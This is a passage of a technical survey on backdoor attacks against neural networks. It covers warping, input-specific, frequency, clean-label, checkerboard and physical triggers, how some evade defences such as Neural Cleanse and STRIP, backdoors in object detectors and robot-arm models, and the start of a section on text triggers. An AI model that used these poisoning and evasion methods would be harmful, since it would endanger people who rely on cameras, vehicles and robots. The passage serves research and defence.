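*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method calculates an anomaly index from the mask sizes. It takes the difference between the smallest mask size and the median, then divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a mask size from the median. The method counts any index above 2 as a backdoor. Suppose nine labels in a model have mask sizes of 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 74, and the target label has a mask size of 9. The median is 60.5 and the median absolute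 deviation is 5.5, so the index is 51.5 / 8.15, or 6.3, and the method detects the backdoor. If the target label's mask size were 48, the index would be 1.5 and the model would pass.

The test does not support the same paper's claim that a model scoring above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If clean labels' mask sizes follow a bell curve, each label has about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to score above 2. A clean model with ten labels would then have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, and one with 1,000 labels would have about 23 labels wrongly flagged.

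The size penalty also explains why the method suits small patches. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a solid three-by-three patch has a mask sum of 9. A 20% overlay changes all 1,024 pixels, so its mask sum is about 205, and Neural Cleanse can measure a trigger as large even when it looks faint to a person. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that a trigger resembling a natural reflection can escape detection for this reason even when the search reconstructs it. The search can also converge on a poor solution and miss an ordinary patch.

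Attempts to detect faint triggers have had mixed results. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a CIFAR-10 model with an imperceptible trigger had an anomaly index of 0.81, lower than a clean model's 1.32. But in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Neural Cleanse detected faint triggers that worked on images from every class. It missed those that worked on images from only one class, which violate its assumption that one pattern makes the model give every image the target label.

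Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, including in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), but newer attacks can defeat it more thoroughly. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, with a backdoor that responds only when certain features occur together. Neural Cleanse's search found large masks that worked for arbitrary labels, so mask size no longer identified the real target label. Restricting the search to small masks did not help.

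### Fixed triggers on newer vision models

By 2025, a fixed patch was one of the easier triggers to defend against. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that many established defences work against reusable patches but struggle with input-specific triggers. Some newer vision models are also harder to backdoor with a patch in the corner.

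Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts. The model cuts an image into tiles, and a component called a router sends each tile to only some of the experts. Some models also discard the tiles that the router scores lowest, which are often background, so a trigger in the corner may never reach an expert.

te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025), in *BadPatches*, compared two ways of placing a black trigger of 144 pixels. One was a single 12-by-12 square in the upper left corner. The other divided the same number of pixels into sixteen small squares and put them on the tiles that stood out most, usually those showing the main object. The small squares' positions depend on the image, so this version is partly input-specific. The table gives the attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, averaged over five runs.

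| Model | Tiles kept | One square in the corner | Small squares on prominent tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 50% | 1.6% | 84.5% |
| E³ | 30% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| ViMoE | 100% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| pMoE | 25% | 58.5% | 96.6% |

The corner square needed more poisoned examples to work. On V-MoE, its success rate rose to 63.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 98.4% at 5%.

te Lintelo and colleagues explain the gap by saying that routers discard the corner tile or that tile boundaries cut the trigger into pieces. The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. ViMoE keeps every tile, yet the corner square did badly there, while E³ discards 70% of its tiles and the corner square did well. The models also used different datasets, which makes them hard to compare. And the second method changes the number of squares as well as their position, so some of its advantage may come from repeating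 the trigger sixteen times. A test with one small square on the main object would help to separate the two effects.

In the paper, poisoning only 0.01% of the training data with a cartoon overlay copied into every tile produced an 83.2% attack success rate on pMoE. With the same trigger and poisoning rate, the other three models' success rates ranged from 4.5% to 35.2%.

The team also tried to remove the backdoor from V-MoE by pruning, which deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. Pruning alone had almost no effect on either version of the trigger. After five more rounds of training on clean data, the corner square's success rate fell from 63.6% to about 4%, but the small squares' rate fell only from 93.3% to between 31% and 35%.

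## Image triggers that are hard to see or keep correct labels

Patches and overlays put the same pixels in every poisoned image. A person who inspects the data may notice them, and a search such as Neural Cleanse may reconstruct them from the model. From about 2019, researchers therefore designed fainter triggers and triggers with no fixed pattern. They also found ways to poison data without mislabeling any image. Most of these experiments used small, now outdated classifiers, but an attack from May 2026 shows the ideas still work on newer networks.

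### Warping the image

Warping moves the content of an image slightly without adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) laid a k × k grid of control points over the image, gave each point a small random shift, and filled in the shifts between them to make a smooth field that bends the whole image. The strength s sets the average size of the shifts, and a larger k lets the image bend in more places. The main experiments used k = 4 and s = 0.5, at which a round sign may look slightly uneven or a straight edge may curve a little.

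The attacker creates the field once and applies it to every poisoned image. The changes in pixel values depend on the image, but the movement is always the same, so the network can learn it. Nguyen and Tran avoided simple rotations and changes of perspective because ordinary photographs already contain them, so such a trigger would not be rare.

The attackers controlled the training and warped 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.6% and clean accuracy was about 94%. On traffic signs, both figures were about 99%. Eight random warping fields gave almost the same results on CIFAR-10, so the attack does not depend on finding a particular field.

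When the model was trained only on clean and warped images, the attack worked, but the model unexpectedly learned small pixel-level side effects of warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor because it could reproduce those side effects with a few scattered pixels.

Nguyen and Tran fixed this by warping another 20% of the training images with randomly altered versions of the field and keeping their correct labels. Side effects common to all warps then appeared with many different labels, so only the attacker's own field still predicted the target output. The model correctly classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images warped with altered fields, 0.6 percentage points below its accuracy on clean images. These images therefore falsely triggered the backdoor at most 6.5% of the time, and probably much less often, because most of the errors were likely ordinary mistakes.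 Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the model.

Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 participants and asked them to judge whether 50 traffic-sign images, half of them warped, were genuine. The participants accepted 38.6% of the warped images. For patches, overlays, stripes and artificial reflections, the figure was below 9%. The participants still caught most of the warped images, so the paper's description of the attack as "imperceptible" is too strong. But they also rejected 17.4% of the clean images, and someone checking a dataset without knowing what to look for would probably catch fewer warped ones.

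### A different pattern for each image

An input-specific trigger has no fixed pattern or fixed movement. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran trained a second network, the generator, alongside the classifier. The generator takes an image and produces a pattern for that image alone. The classifier learns two rules:

image A + pattern made for A → target output

image A + pattern made for B → correct label of A

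A further penalty stops the generator from producing similar patterns for different images. The attack needs both this penalty and the second rule. Without the second rule, a pattern made for one image also worked on others, and the model's Neural Cleanse anomaly index was 9.43, far above the threshold of 2. When the penalty was removed instead, the generator produced the same pattern for every image, so the two rules contradicted each other and training failed.

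The classifier therefore learns how a pattern relates to its image, which it can do because one generator makes all the patterns by the same rule. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on traffic signs. When Nguyen and Tran paired CIFAR-10 images with the wrong patterns, the model classified 88.2% of them correctly, compared with 94.7% of clean images, so mismatched patterns still caused some errors. The patterns are also easy to see and, as Nguyen and Tran acknowledge, look unnatural.

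Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, made the patterns faint and did not need to control the training. Their attack, usually called ISSBA, borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. An encoder network hides a short piece of text, such as the name of the target class, in the image as faint noise. A decoder network is trained with the encoder to recover the text, which ensures that the message survives. The noise depends on the image, even though the text is always the same.

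The victim's classifier learns to assign images with the hidden text to the target class, even though it never uses the decoder. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in two datasets, one containing 200 kinds of object and the other containing the faces of 100 people. They report that the attack worked on models with and without defences.

They argue that most defences of the time, including Neural Cleanse, depended on the trigger being the same in every image. STRIP, another of these defences, lays other pictures over a suspicious input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. A fixed patch usually keeps working under the overlay, but an input-specific pattern no longer matches the altered image, so the prediction changes as it would for a clean input.

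The drawback is that the attacker must compute a new pattern for each image at test time. This is easy when uploading a file, but a printed sticker cannot change to suit each image a passing camera captures.

### Hiding a trigger in an image's frequencies

A computer can describe a row of pixels as an average brightness plus a sum of waves, instead of a list of brightness values. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like the brightness of a clear sky, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels, as sharp edges and fine textures do. The row 120, 120, 120, 120 has an average of 120 and no waves. The row 125, 115, 125, 115 has the same average plus a wave that alternates at every pixel, which is the highest frequency an image can hold.

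The two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, turns a 32-by-32 grid of pixel values into a 32-by-32 grid of wave strengths, and the inverse transform turns the strengths back into pixel values. Each wave covers the whole grid, so changing the strength of one wave changes many pixels by a small amount.

FTrojan, introduced in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), uses this. It separates an image's colour from its brightness, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It then adds a fixed amount to one medium-frequency and one high-frequency wave in the colour information. The waves and amounts are the same in every image, so FTrojan is a fixed trigger spread thinly over the picture. At moderate strengths, the altered images look almost the same as the originals. The average attack success rate across several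 tasks was 98.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.56 percentage points.

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) chose frequencies differently, altering those to which the model is most sensitive.

### Traces that people cannot see

A trigger that people overlook can be obvious in an image's frequency spectrum. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. Because high frequencies are normally so weak, even a small addition there stands out.

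Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined eight types of trigger and found strong high-frequency traces in all of them, including those designed to be invisible. They give several causes:

- A patch has sharp edges.
- An overlay mixes two unrelated pictures, so neighbouring pixels match less well.
- Faint noise that an attacker has optimised to fool a network is usually high-frequency to begin with.
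- Networks that generate images enlarge small grids into bigger ones, which leaves regular traces.

They then trained a detector, without using any of these triggers, to tell clean images from copies they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. Judging from the published accuracy figures, it also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. At that rate, if 1% of a set of traffic-sign images were poisoned, more than nine in ten of the flagged images would be clean. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to traffic signs wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean ones, or about 17% after extra training on 200 traffic-sign images.

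Zeng and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could avoid leaving high-frequency traces. Filtering the high frequencies out of ordinary patches and pictures worked badly, with an average attack success rate of 75.5% and a fall in clean accuracy from 85.5% to 76.3%. They had more success searching for a smooth pattern that already pushed a clean model towards one label. With 10% of the training data poisoned, this trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time, with clean accuracy at 84.5%. The network learned the trigger early, reaching a success rate of about 95% while its training accuracy was still below 30%.

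The smooth trigger could still be detected. After Zeng and colleagues retrained their detector on examples of it, the detector distinguished clean images from triggered ones with 82.5% accuracy.

Later attacks were designed to be faint in both pixels and frequencies. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) reports that a plot of an image's frequencies reveals the triggers of both FTrojan and an attack that mixes the low frequencies of two pictures. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for which low frequencies to change, and by how much, while penalising large changes. One penalty limits the change in both pixels and frequencies, because the total squared change is the same whether it is added up over pixels or wave strengths. Two triggers with the same total can still leave very different traces, depending on which frequencies they change.

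### Why correct labels make an attack harder

In the attacks above, most poisoned examples have the wrong label. A reviewer who finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit" may become suspicious even if the trigger is invisible. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as real speed-limit signs.

When poisoned images keep their correct labels, the trigger is much less useful to the model during training. If a stop sign is mislabelled as a speed-limit sign, only the trigger predicts that label, but a real speed-limit sign has a printed number, so the model can classify it correctly without learning the trigger. The attacker therefore has to make the trigger easier to learn than the sign's own features, or make those features less useful.

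Clean-label attacks can poison only the target class, so in a dataset with ten equal classes, poisoning 1% of the data means adding the trigger to 10% of the target class.

### Weakening the object's own features

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, made the poisoned images hard to classify before adding the trigger. One of their methods uses a second model. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) writes it as an optimisation problem:

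choose x' to maximise L(x', y), subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and L is the second model's loss, which is high when that model gets the label wrong. The limit ε keeps the altered image x' close to x. The other method uses an image-generating network to shift the image partway towards another class. In both cases a person still sees the right object, but the object is harder for the classifier to recognise, so the classifier relies more on the trigger.

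*HaS-Nets* (2020) tested the second method with a quarter of the target class poisoned, which is 2.5% of the training set on CIFAR-10. Before any defence was applied, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class, but its internal features, the numbers a network computes before choosing a label, resemble those of a patched image from another class. In the main experiments, the victim retrains only the final layer of an existing network. That layer receives only the features, so training it to assign the poisoned images to the target class also trains it to assign patched images to that class.

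Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class and trained a classifier to separate that class from one other. The poisoned images made up about 6% of the whole training set. The classifier labeled 98% of clean images correctly but assigned about 60% of patched images from the other class to the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image and appeared in random places. The attacker must guess well which features the victim will use, and retraining the whole network could change them.

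### Stripes and a checkerboard

Barni, Kallas and Tondi took a simpler approach in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019). They added the same wave to each poisoned image:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j its column and m the number of columns. The frequency f is the number of waves across the image, and Δ is the largest change in brightness. The change does not depend on the row, so the pattern consists of vertical stripes. One example in the paper, a traffic sign, uses Δ = 20 and f = 6. In an image 48 pixels wide, each wave would cover eight columns. Brightness would rise by 20 in the second column, stay the same in the fourth and fall by 20 in the sixth.

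People can often see the stripes. In Nguyen and Tran's test, participants accepted only 2.7% of striped images as genuine. As with overlays, the attack works better when the pattern is stronger at test time than in training.

In May 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues published *Checkerboard*, which derives a pattern mathematically instead of choosing one by hand. They looked for a pattern that shifts images as far as possible relative to their natural variation, which favours low-variance directions. Measuring that variation would require data, so they assumed only that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. If gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1, this leads to the score:

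score = λ × (sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over neighbouring pixels) + β × (sum of gᵢ² over all pixels)

For any positive weights λ and β, a checkerboard gets the highest possible score. Each squared difference is at most 4, which happens when one neighbour is +1 and the other is −1. A checkerboard reaches this maximum for every horizontal and vertical pair, and every gᵢ² also equals its maximum of 1. The only other pattern with the same score is the checkerboard with its two colours swapped. The attacker slightly brightens the pixels on one colour and slightly darkens those on the other.

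Yang and colleagues limited the change to 10 on the 255-point brightness scale and poisoned 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. A clean model gave the target output on about 5% of the same triggered images. With only one poisoned image, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time.

They also tested earlier clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10:

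| Attack | 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the dataset) | 500 poisoned images (1% of the dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 0.4% | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | 95.7% | 100% |

In the first column, all three attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, which made the stripes half as strong as in Barni, Kallas and Tondi's traffic-sign example. In the second column, the older attacks used their published settings and the checkerboard used a stronger pattern, with a limit of 16. The checkerboard's clearest advantage over the stripes is therefore that it needs far fewer poisoned images.

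The checkerboard was less effective in harder settings. On a 100-class set of larger photographs, it succeeded 83.8% of the time with a limit of 16 and 520 poisoned images, which made up 0.4% of the dataset and 40% of the target class. Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack. The success rate on ViT-Small was 36% with 20 poisoned images and 54% with 100. The rate was 79% on a transformer pretrained on a large photo collection and then trained further on the 100-class set.

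Yang and colleagues also checked the theory by measuring the variation in CIFAR-10 and computing patterns from it. A pattern restricted to brightness looked much like a checkerboard and succeeded 93.5% of the time. Letting the pattern vary separately in each colour gave the search more low-variance directions, but the success rate was only 10.2%. Low variance is therefore not enough, because the network must also be able to pick up the pattern, which the score does not measure.

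The checkerboard is high-frequency, but FREAK, a detector built for high-frequency triggers, caught 49% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's low strength.

### Faint triggers and image processing

Image processing can erase a trigger before the model sees it. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that blur, compression or noise can easily destroy invisible triggers because these triggers change the image so little. They recommend visible triggers that look like a natural part of the scene.

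A trigger's visibility depends on its frequency as well as its strength. High-frequency changes are harder for people to see, but smoothing filters remove them first and leave low-frequency changes, which people notice if they are strong. FTrojan combines a medium and a high frequency as a compromise.

Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off by processing CIFAR-10 images before classification. They compared the original checkerboard, which alternates at every pixel, with a coarser one made of two-by-two-pixel squares. Both changed pixel values by at most 10.

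| Processing | Clean accuracy | Success of fine checkerboard (20 poisoned images) | Success of coarse checkerboard (100 poisoned images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate blur | 93.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 92.4% | 0.6% | 47.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | about 91.5% | 0.8% | 23.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.7% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

JPEG compression at quality 85 almost completely disabled the fine pattern and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. At quality 95, which discards much less detail, the fine pattern still worked 44.8% of the time. The coarse pattern survived better but was harder to learn. With 20 poisoned images and no processing, it succeeded only 33.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the fine one. The coarse pattern's results in the table used five times as many poisoned images, which partly explains its better survival. Making either pattern stronger at test time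 usually helped it survive, but also made it easier to see.

Resizing can also erase a trigger. If a program halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, a fine checkerboard cancels out exactly because each block contains two brightened and two darkened pixels. The coarse checkerboard becomes a fine one, and the six sinusoidal waves still span the image.

Cropping can remove a corner patch entirely, but it leaves part of a pattern that covers the whole image. That part may no longer match the original. For example, cutting one column of pixels from the left swaps the colours of a fine checkerboard and shifts the sinusoidal stripes. Whether the trigger still works depends partly on whether the model was trained on similar crops. Developers often crop training images at random to make models more robust.

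Warping may survive processing better than faint noise because it moves whole shapes and edges, which remain after fine detail is lost. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and 48 of them (96%) still produced the target output. This was a single set-up, so the result is weak evidence about other cameras, distances or lighting.

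## Physical objects and natural scene features as triggers

Most of the triggers described so far require the attacker to edit the image file before the model reads it. An attacker who wants to fool a door camera or a car can rarely do that, but can instead put an object in front of the camera or choose a feature that some scenes already contain as the trigger.

### What a camera does to a trigger

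A sticker on a real sign looks different from one photo to the next, whereas a digital corner patch has the same pixel values in every image. At twice the distance, the sticker covers about a quarter as many pixels. From the side, a square sticker looks like a slanted quadrilateral. Shade darkens it, movement blurs its edges, and a passing cyclist may hide half of it. The trigger operation T therefore stands for a family of alterations, and the attacker cannot choose which one the camera records.

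In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a backdoor works when the model learns the trigger at only one size and position. They trained an object detector on images 640 pixels wide, with a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at the original patch size, about 70% at double the width and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Position mattered even more. In a further test, success averaged about 83% within a few dozen pixels of the training position, but only about 6% over the whole image. Alternating between two training positions raised the whole-image average to between 17% and 47%, depending on the positions.

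To train the model on many appearances of the trigger, a mug, the researchers photographed it from different angles and pasted it into the training images at random sizes and positions. They also pasted it into the test images, so the results cover changes in size, angle and position but not the lighting and blur of a real scene.

### Worn objects and face recognition

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used real objects as triggers throughout their main experiment. They took 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. In 2,670 of these, the volunteer wore one of seven trigger objects. They then adapted three face-recognition networks, all now outdated, to tell the ten people apart. A quarter of the training photographs showed people wearing the trigger object and were labeled with the name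 of one target person. The table gives averages over all ten possible targets.

| Object | Success, VGG16 | Success, DenseNet | Success, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
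| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

Without a trigger, the networks gave the target's name 10% of the time, presumably because a tenth of the photographs showed the target.

The earrings worked poorly as triggers because people wear them off the face. The tattoos were about as small but worked well, so size doesn't explain the difference. When the team digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the other objects off the face lowered their success rates, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's decisions showed that it relied on the centre of the face. The team had retrained only the last two layers of a network built for faces, which may have made it harder for the network to learn a trigger elsewhere in the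 picture.

The 25% poisoning rate was high, but the dataset was so small that this came to only about 140 photographs. In a harder test, the team mixed the volunteers' photographs with those of 65 public figures and chose one of those figures as the target. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 85% with dot stickers and 68% with white tape.

An attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana into the training images, and the real objects then triggered the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted ones. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to make people in the training images appear to wear black sunglasses. The edited images look natural, but the trigger is still digital.

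The sunglasses and bandana also kept working as triggers when the 2020 team added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs, even when clean accuracy fell noticeably. Such processing would erase many faint triggers. For some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with clean accuracy.

Four defences designed for digital triggers did poorly. Among them, Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the models backdoored with dot stickers but none of those backdoored with a tattoo or bandana. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on an input, caught only 11% to 41% of triggered photographs because the overlay obscured the trigger objects. Spectral signatures found just over 40% of the poisoned photographs, but removing those photographs and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

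### Trigger objects already in public datasets

Collecting thousands of photographs is slow, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for suitable ones in two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images (*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, 2022). If a collection has many pictures of a guitar beside someone in jeans, an attacker can make the jeans a trigger by changing the label on those pictures, without editing the pixels.

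The team represented each image collection as a network of objects and linked any two that appeared in the same image. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects, which gives the attacker enough examples in several classes. The team then chose classes that seldom appeared together, so that the model would not mistake an object from one of those classes for the trigger. Candidate triggers included jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs.

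The attack success rate averaged 68% for three Open Images triggers at a poisoning rate of 20%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for a model without a backdoor. Skipping the check for overlapping classes reduced attack success to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%. These backdoors were weaker than those in the face experiment, perhaps because jeans, for example, vary in colour, shape and how much of them is visible.

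The search favours common objects, which makes accidental triggering more likely. The team excluded people and body parts for this reason but kept jeans. If one in twenty images sent to a service contained jeans, then at a 68% success rate about 34,000 of every million images would give the target output without any action by the attacker. The reported clean accuracy does not include these errors because it is measured only on images without the trigger object.

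### Semantic triggers

A semantic trigger is a meaningful feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car, so the attacker does not edit pixels at test time. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors with such triggers in a model that 100 participants trained together. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on private data, and a server averages the changes. The attacker controlled one participant and multiplied its change by 100 so that the average would not dilute it.

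The target output was "bird", and the team tried three triggers that already occur in CIFAR-10:

- green cars, with 30 images
- cars with racing stripes, with 21 images
- cars in front of a vertically striped wall, with 12 images

The attack's success rate reached almost 100% after a single round, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. But the tests used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out images per trigger, so they are weak evidence that the attack works on green cars in general.

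The backdoor also faded as honest participants continued training, faster for green cars than for striped walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the honest participants' data, so ordinary training overwrites the backdoor. In the experiment, only the attacker had images with the trigger feature. Correctly labelled green cars in other participants' data would probably weaken the backdoor sooner.

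The more common a feature is, the more often a trigger based on it fires by accident. Green cars make up at most 0.06% of CIFAR-10's images, so by the rarity bound, a backdoor that responds to all of them and to nothing else can lower accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points, which an ordinary test would miss. But green cars make up as much as 0.6% of the car images. If the same share of cars were green on a road that carries 10,000 cars a day, a traffic camera using the backdoored model would label about 60 cars a day as birds.

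The attacker can avoid this by choosing an object that would not normally appear in the scene, such as a specially made hat, but then someone has to bring it there. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink for attacks on traffic signs, points out that a sticker or cone left in place affects everyone who passes and that the attacker risks exposure when removing it.

Qiu and colleagues also excluded semantic triggers from the scope of the image-transformation defence described earlier, because these triggers differ fundamentally from added patterns. For example, a picture of a green car still shows a green car after it is flipped or compressed.

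### When the model detects objects

A classifier gives an image one label, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A backdoor in a detector can therefore make it miss an object or mislabel it. The attack can also partly succeed, for example if the detector draws two boxes around a stop sign, one labelled "speed limit" and the other still labelled "stop".

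In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) show that the usual attack success rate hides this problem. They tested BadDet, an earlier label-changing attack, on three detectors using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each detector reported the target label for more than 99% of triggered objects but also kept the correct label for 45% to 76% of them.

Their own attack requires control of the training. It adds a penalty whenever a predicted box overlaps a triggered object and gives a high score to that object's original class:

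penalty = −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the box's score for the original class, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.1 when that number is 0.1 and 2.3 when it is 0.9, and it grows without limit as the number approaches 1. This trains the detector to stop outputting the original class, while the ordinary training objective trains it to output the target label or nothing. On COCO, the penalty cut the share of objects that kept their correct label to between 1.5% and 3.2%, while target-label success stayed above 97%.

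The team then tried to make models miss traffic signs, using a blue square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 50%. They trained some models with the square in a fixed position and others with it in random positions. They tested the models on digitally altered images and on signs with physical triggers.

| Detector | Digital, fixed | Digital, random | Physical, fixed | Physical, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
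| FCOS | 93.8% | 83.7% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 89.4% | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 92.3% | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 87.1% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

Switching from digital to physical triggers reduced attack success more than placing the trigger at random positions during training did. Random placement lowered digital success by 5 to 10 points but slightly improved physical success on three of the four detectors.

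Trigger size also mattered. Dunnett and colleagues tested an earlier vanishing attack, which trained with triggers of one size, by scaling the trigger to each object in COCO images. The attack succeeded on 32% to 38% of objects. Training with random trigger sizes raised this to between 55% and 80%.

### Trials on roads and robots

Earlier evidence suggested that object triggers could still work when the camera moves. In *Dangerous Cloaking*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) filmed 19 videos (about 11,800 frames) and reported that a natural object used as a trigger hid its target from four detectors despite changes in distance, angle and lighting.

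Newer driving experiments vary in how realistic they are. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used a real traffic cone in four driving scenes and reports that the trigger worked from various angles. *BadDepth* (2025) attacked models that estimate distance from a single camera and tested them in several kinds of weather, but acknowledges that its trigger is conspicuous. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacked a model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. The model predicted a clear road when a rider in yellow was present. The tests used recorded clips, so the false predictions never steered a car. All these attacks target cameras; lidar and radar need different triggers.

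Robot arms are easier to test safely. Vision-language-action models control them by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. *FlowHijack* (2026) demonstrates triggers on a real arm, using either a common background object or the state of an object in the scene. *AttackVLA* (2025) compared several attacks in 200 trials on a real arm. Its own backdoor made the robot carry out the attacker's task, such as putting fried chicken in a bin, in 50% of triggered trials, while an older backdoor succeeded in 20%. Both succeeded more often in simulation.

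*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen et al., November 2026) used an extra blue cup as the trigger. The attackers wanted a robot to ignore its instructions and put the cup on a white plate whenever the cup was on the table. For each of four tasks, they mixed two poisoned demonstrations with 200 clean ones. They also controlled the fine-tuning, so they had more power than the poisoning rate of about 1% suggests.

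| Test of the π0.5 model | Instructed task completed, no trigger | Attacker's task completed, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four task sets | 93.2% | 80.3% |
| Real arm and camera | 48 of 80 (60.0%) | 46 of 80 (57.5%) |

Much of the gap between simulation and reality probably comes from the arm's clumsiness, since the robot completed the attacker's task almost as often as its ordinary ones. Simulated trials of two other models also suggest that recognising the trigger was easier than handling the object. Even the weaker attacks nearly always sent the arm towards the object, then failed while lifting, carrying or placing it. The real robot failed its instructed task in 72 of the 80 triggered trials, but this overstates the backdoor's effect because a robot without a backdoor also failed 37.5% of its tasks.

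The object's appearance still mattered. In one simulated setting, adjusting its texture, size and position before training raised the success rate from 20.4% to 86.4%. JPEG compression at quality 75 then reduced the rate only to 75.2%, whereas the same compression almost completely disabled the fine checkerboard on CIFAR-10.

One task in the real trials included a natural look-alike for the trigger, a yellow cup that the robot had to put in a tray. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 untriggered trials both with and without the backdoor, so the yellow cup doesn't seem to have acted as a trigger. But 20 trials are too few to rule out occasional misfires, and a kitchen may well contain another blue cup that could set off the backdoor.

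## Rare words and fixed phrases in text

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word such as "movie" is usually one token, while a rare word such as "petrichor" may take several. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one part in 255, which is too little to see, but every edit to a text adds, removes or replaces at least one whole token. However, rarity is easier to measure in text than in images, because anyone can count how often a word appears in a large collection of documents, or corpus. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, divide text triggers into characters, words and sentences, and note that attackers typically choose rare ones.

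### Counting accidental hits

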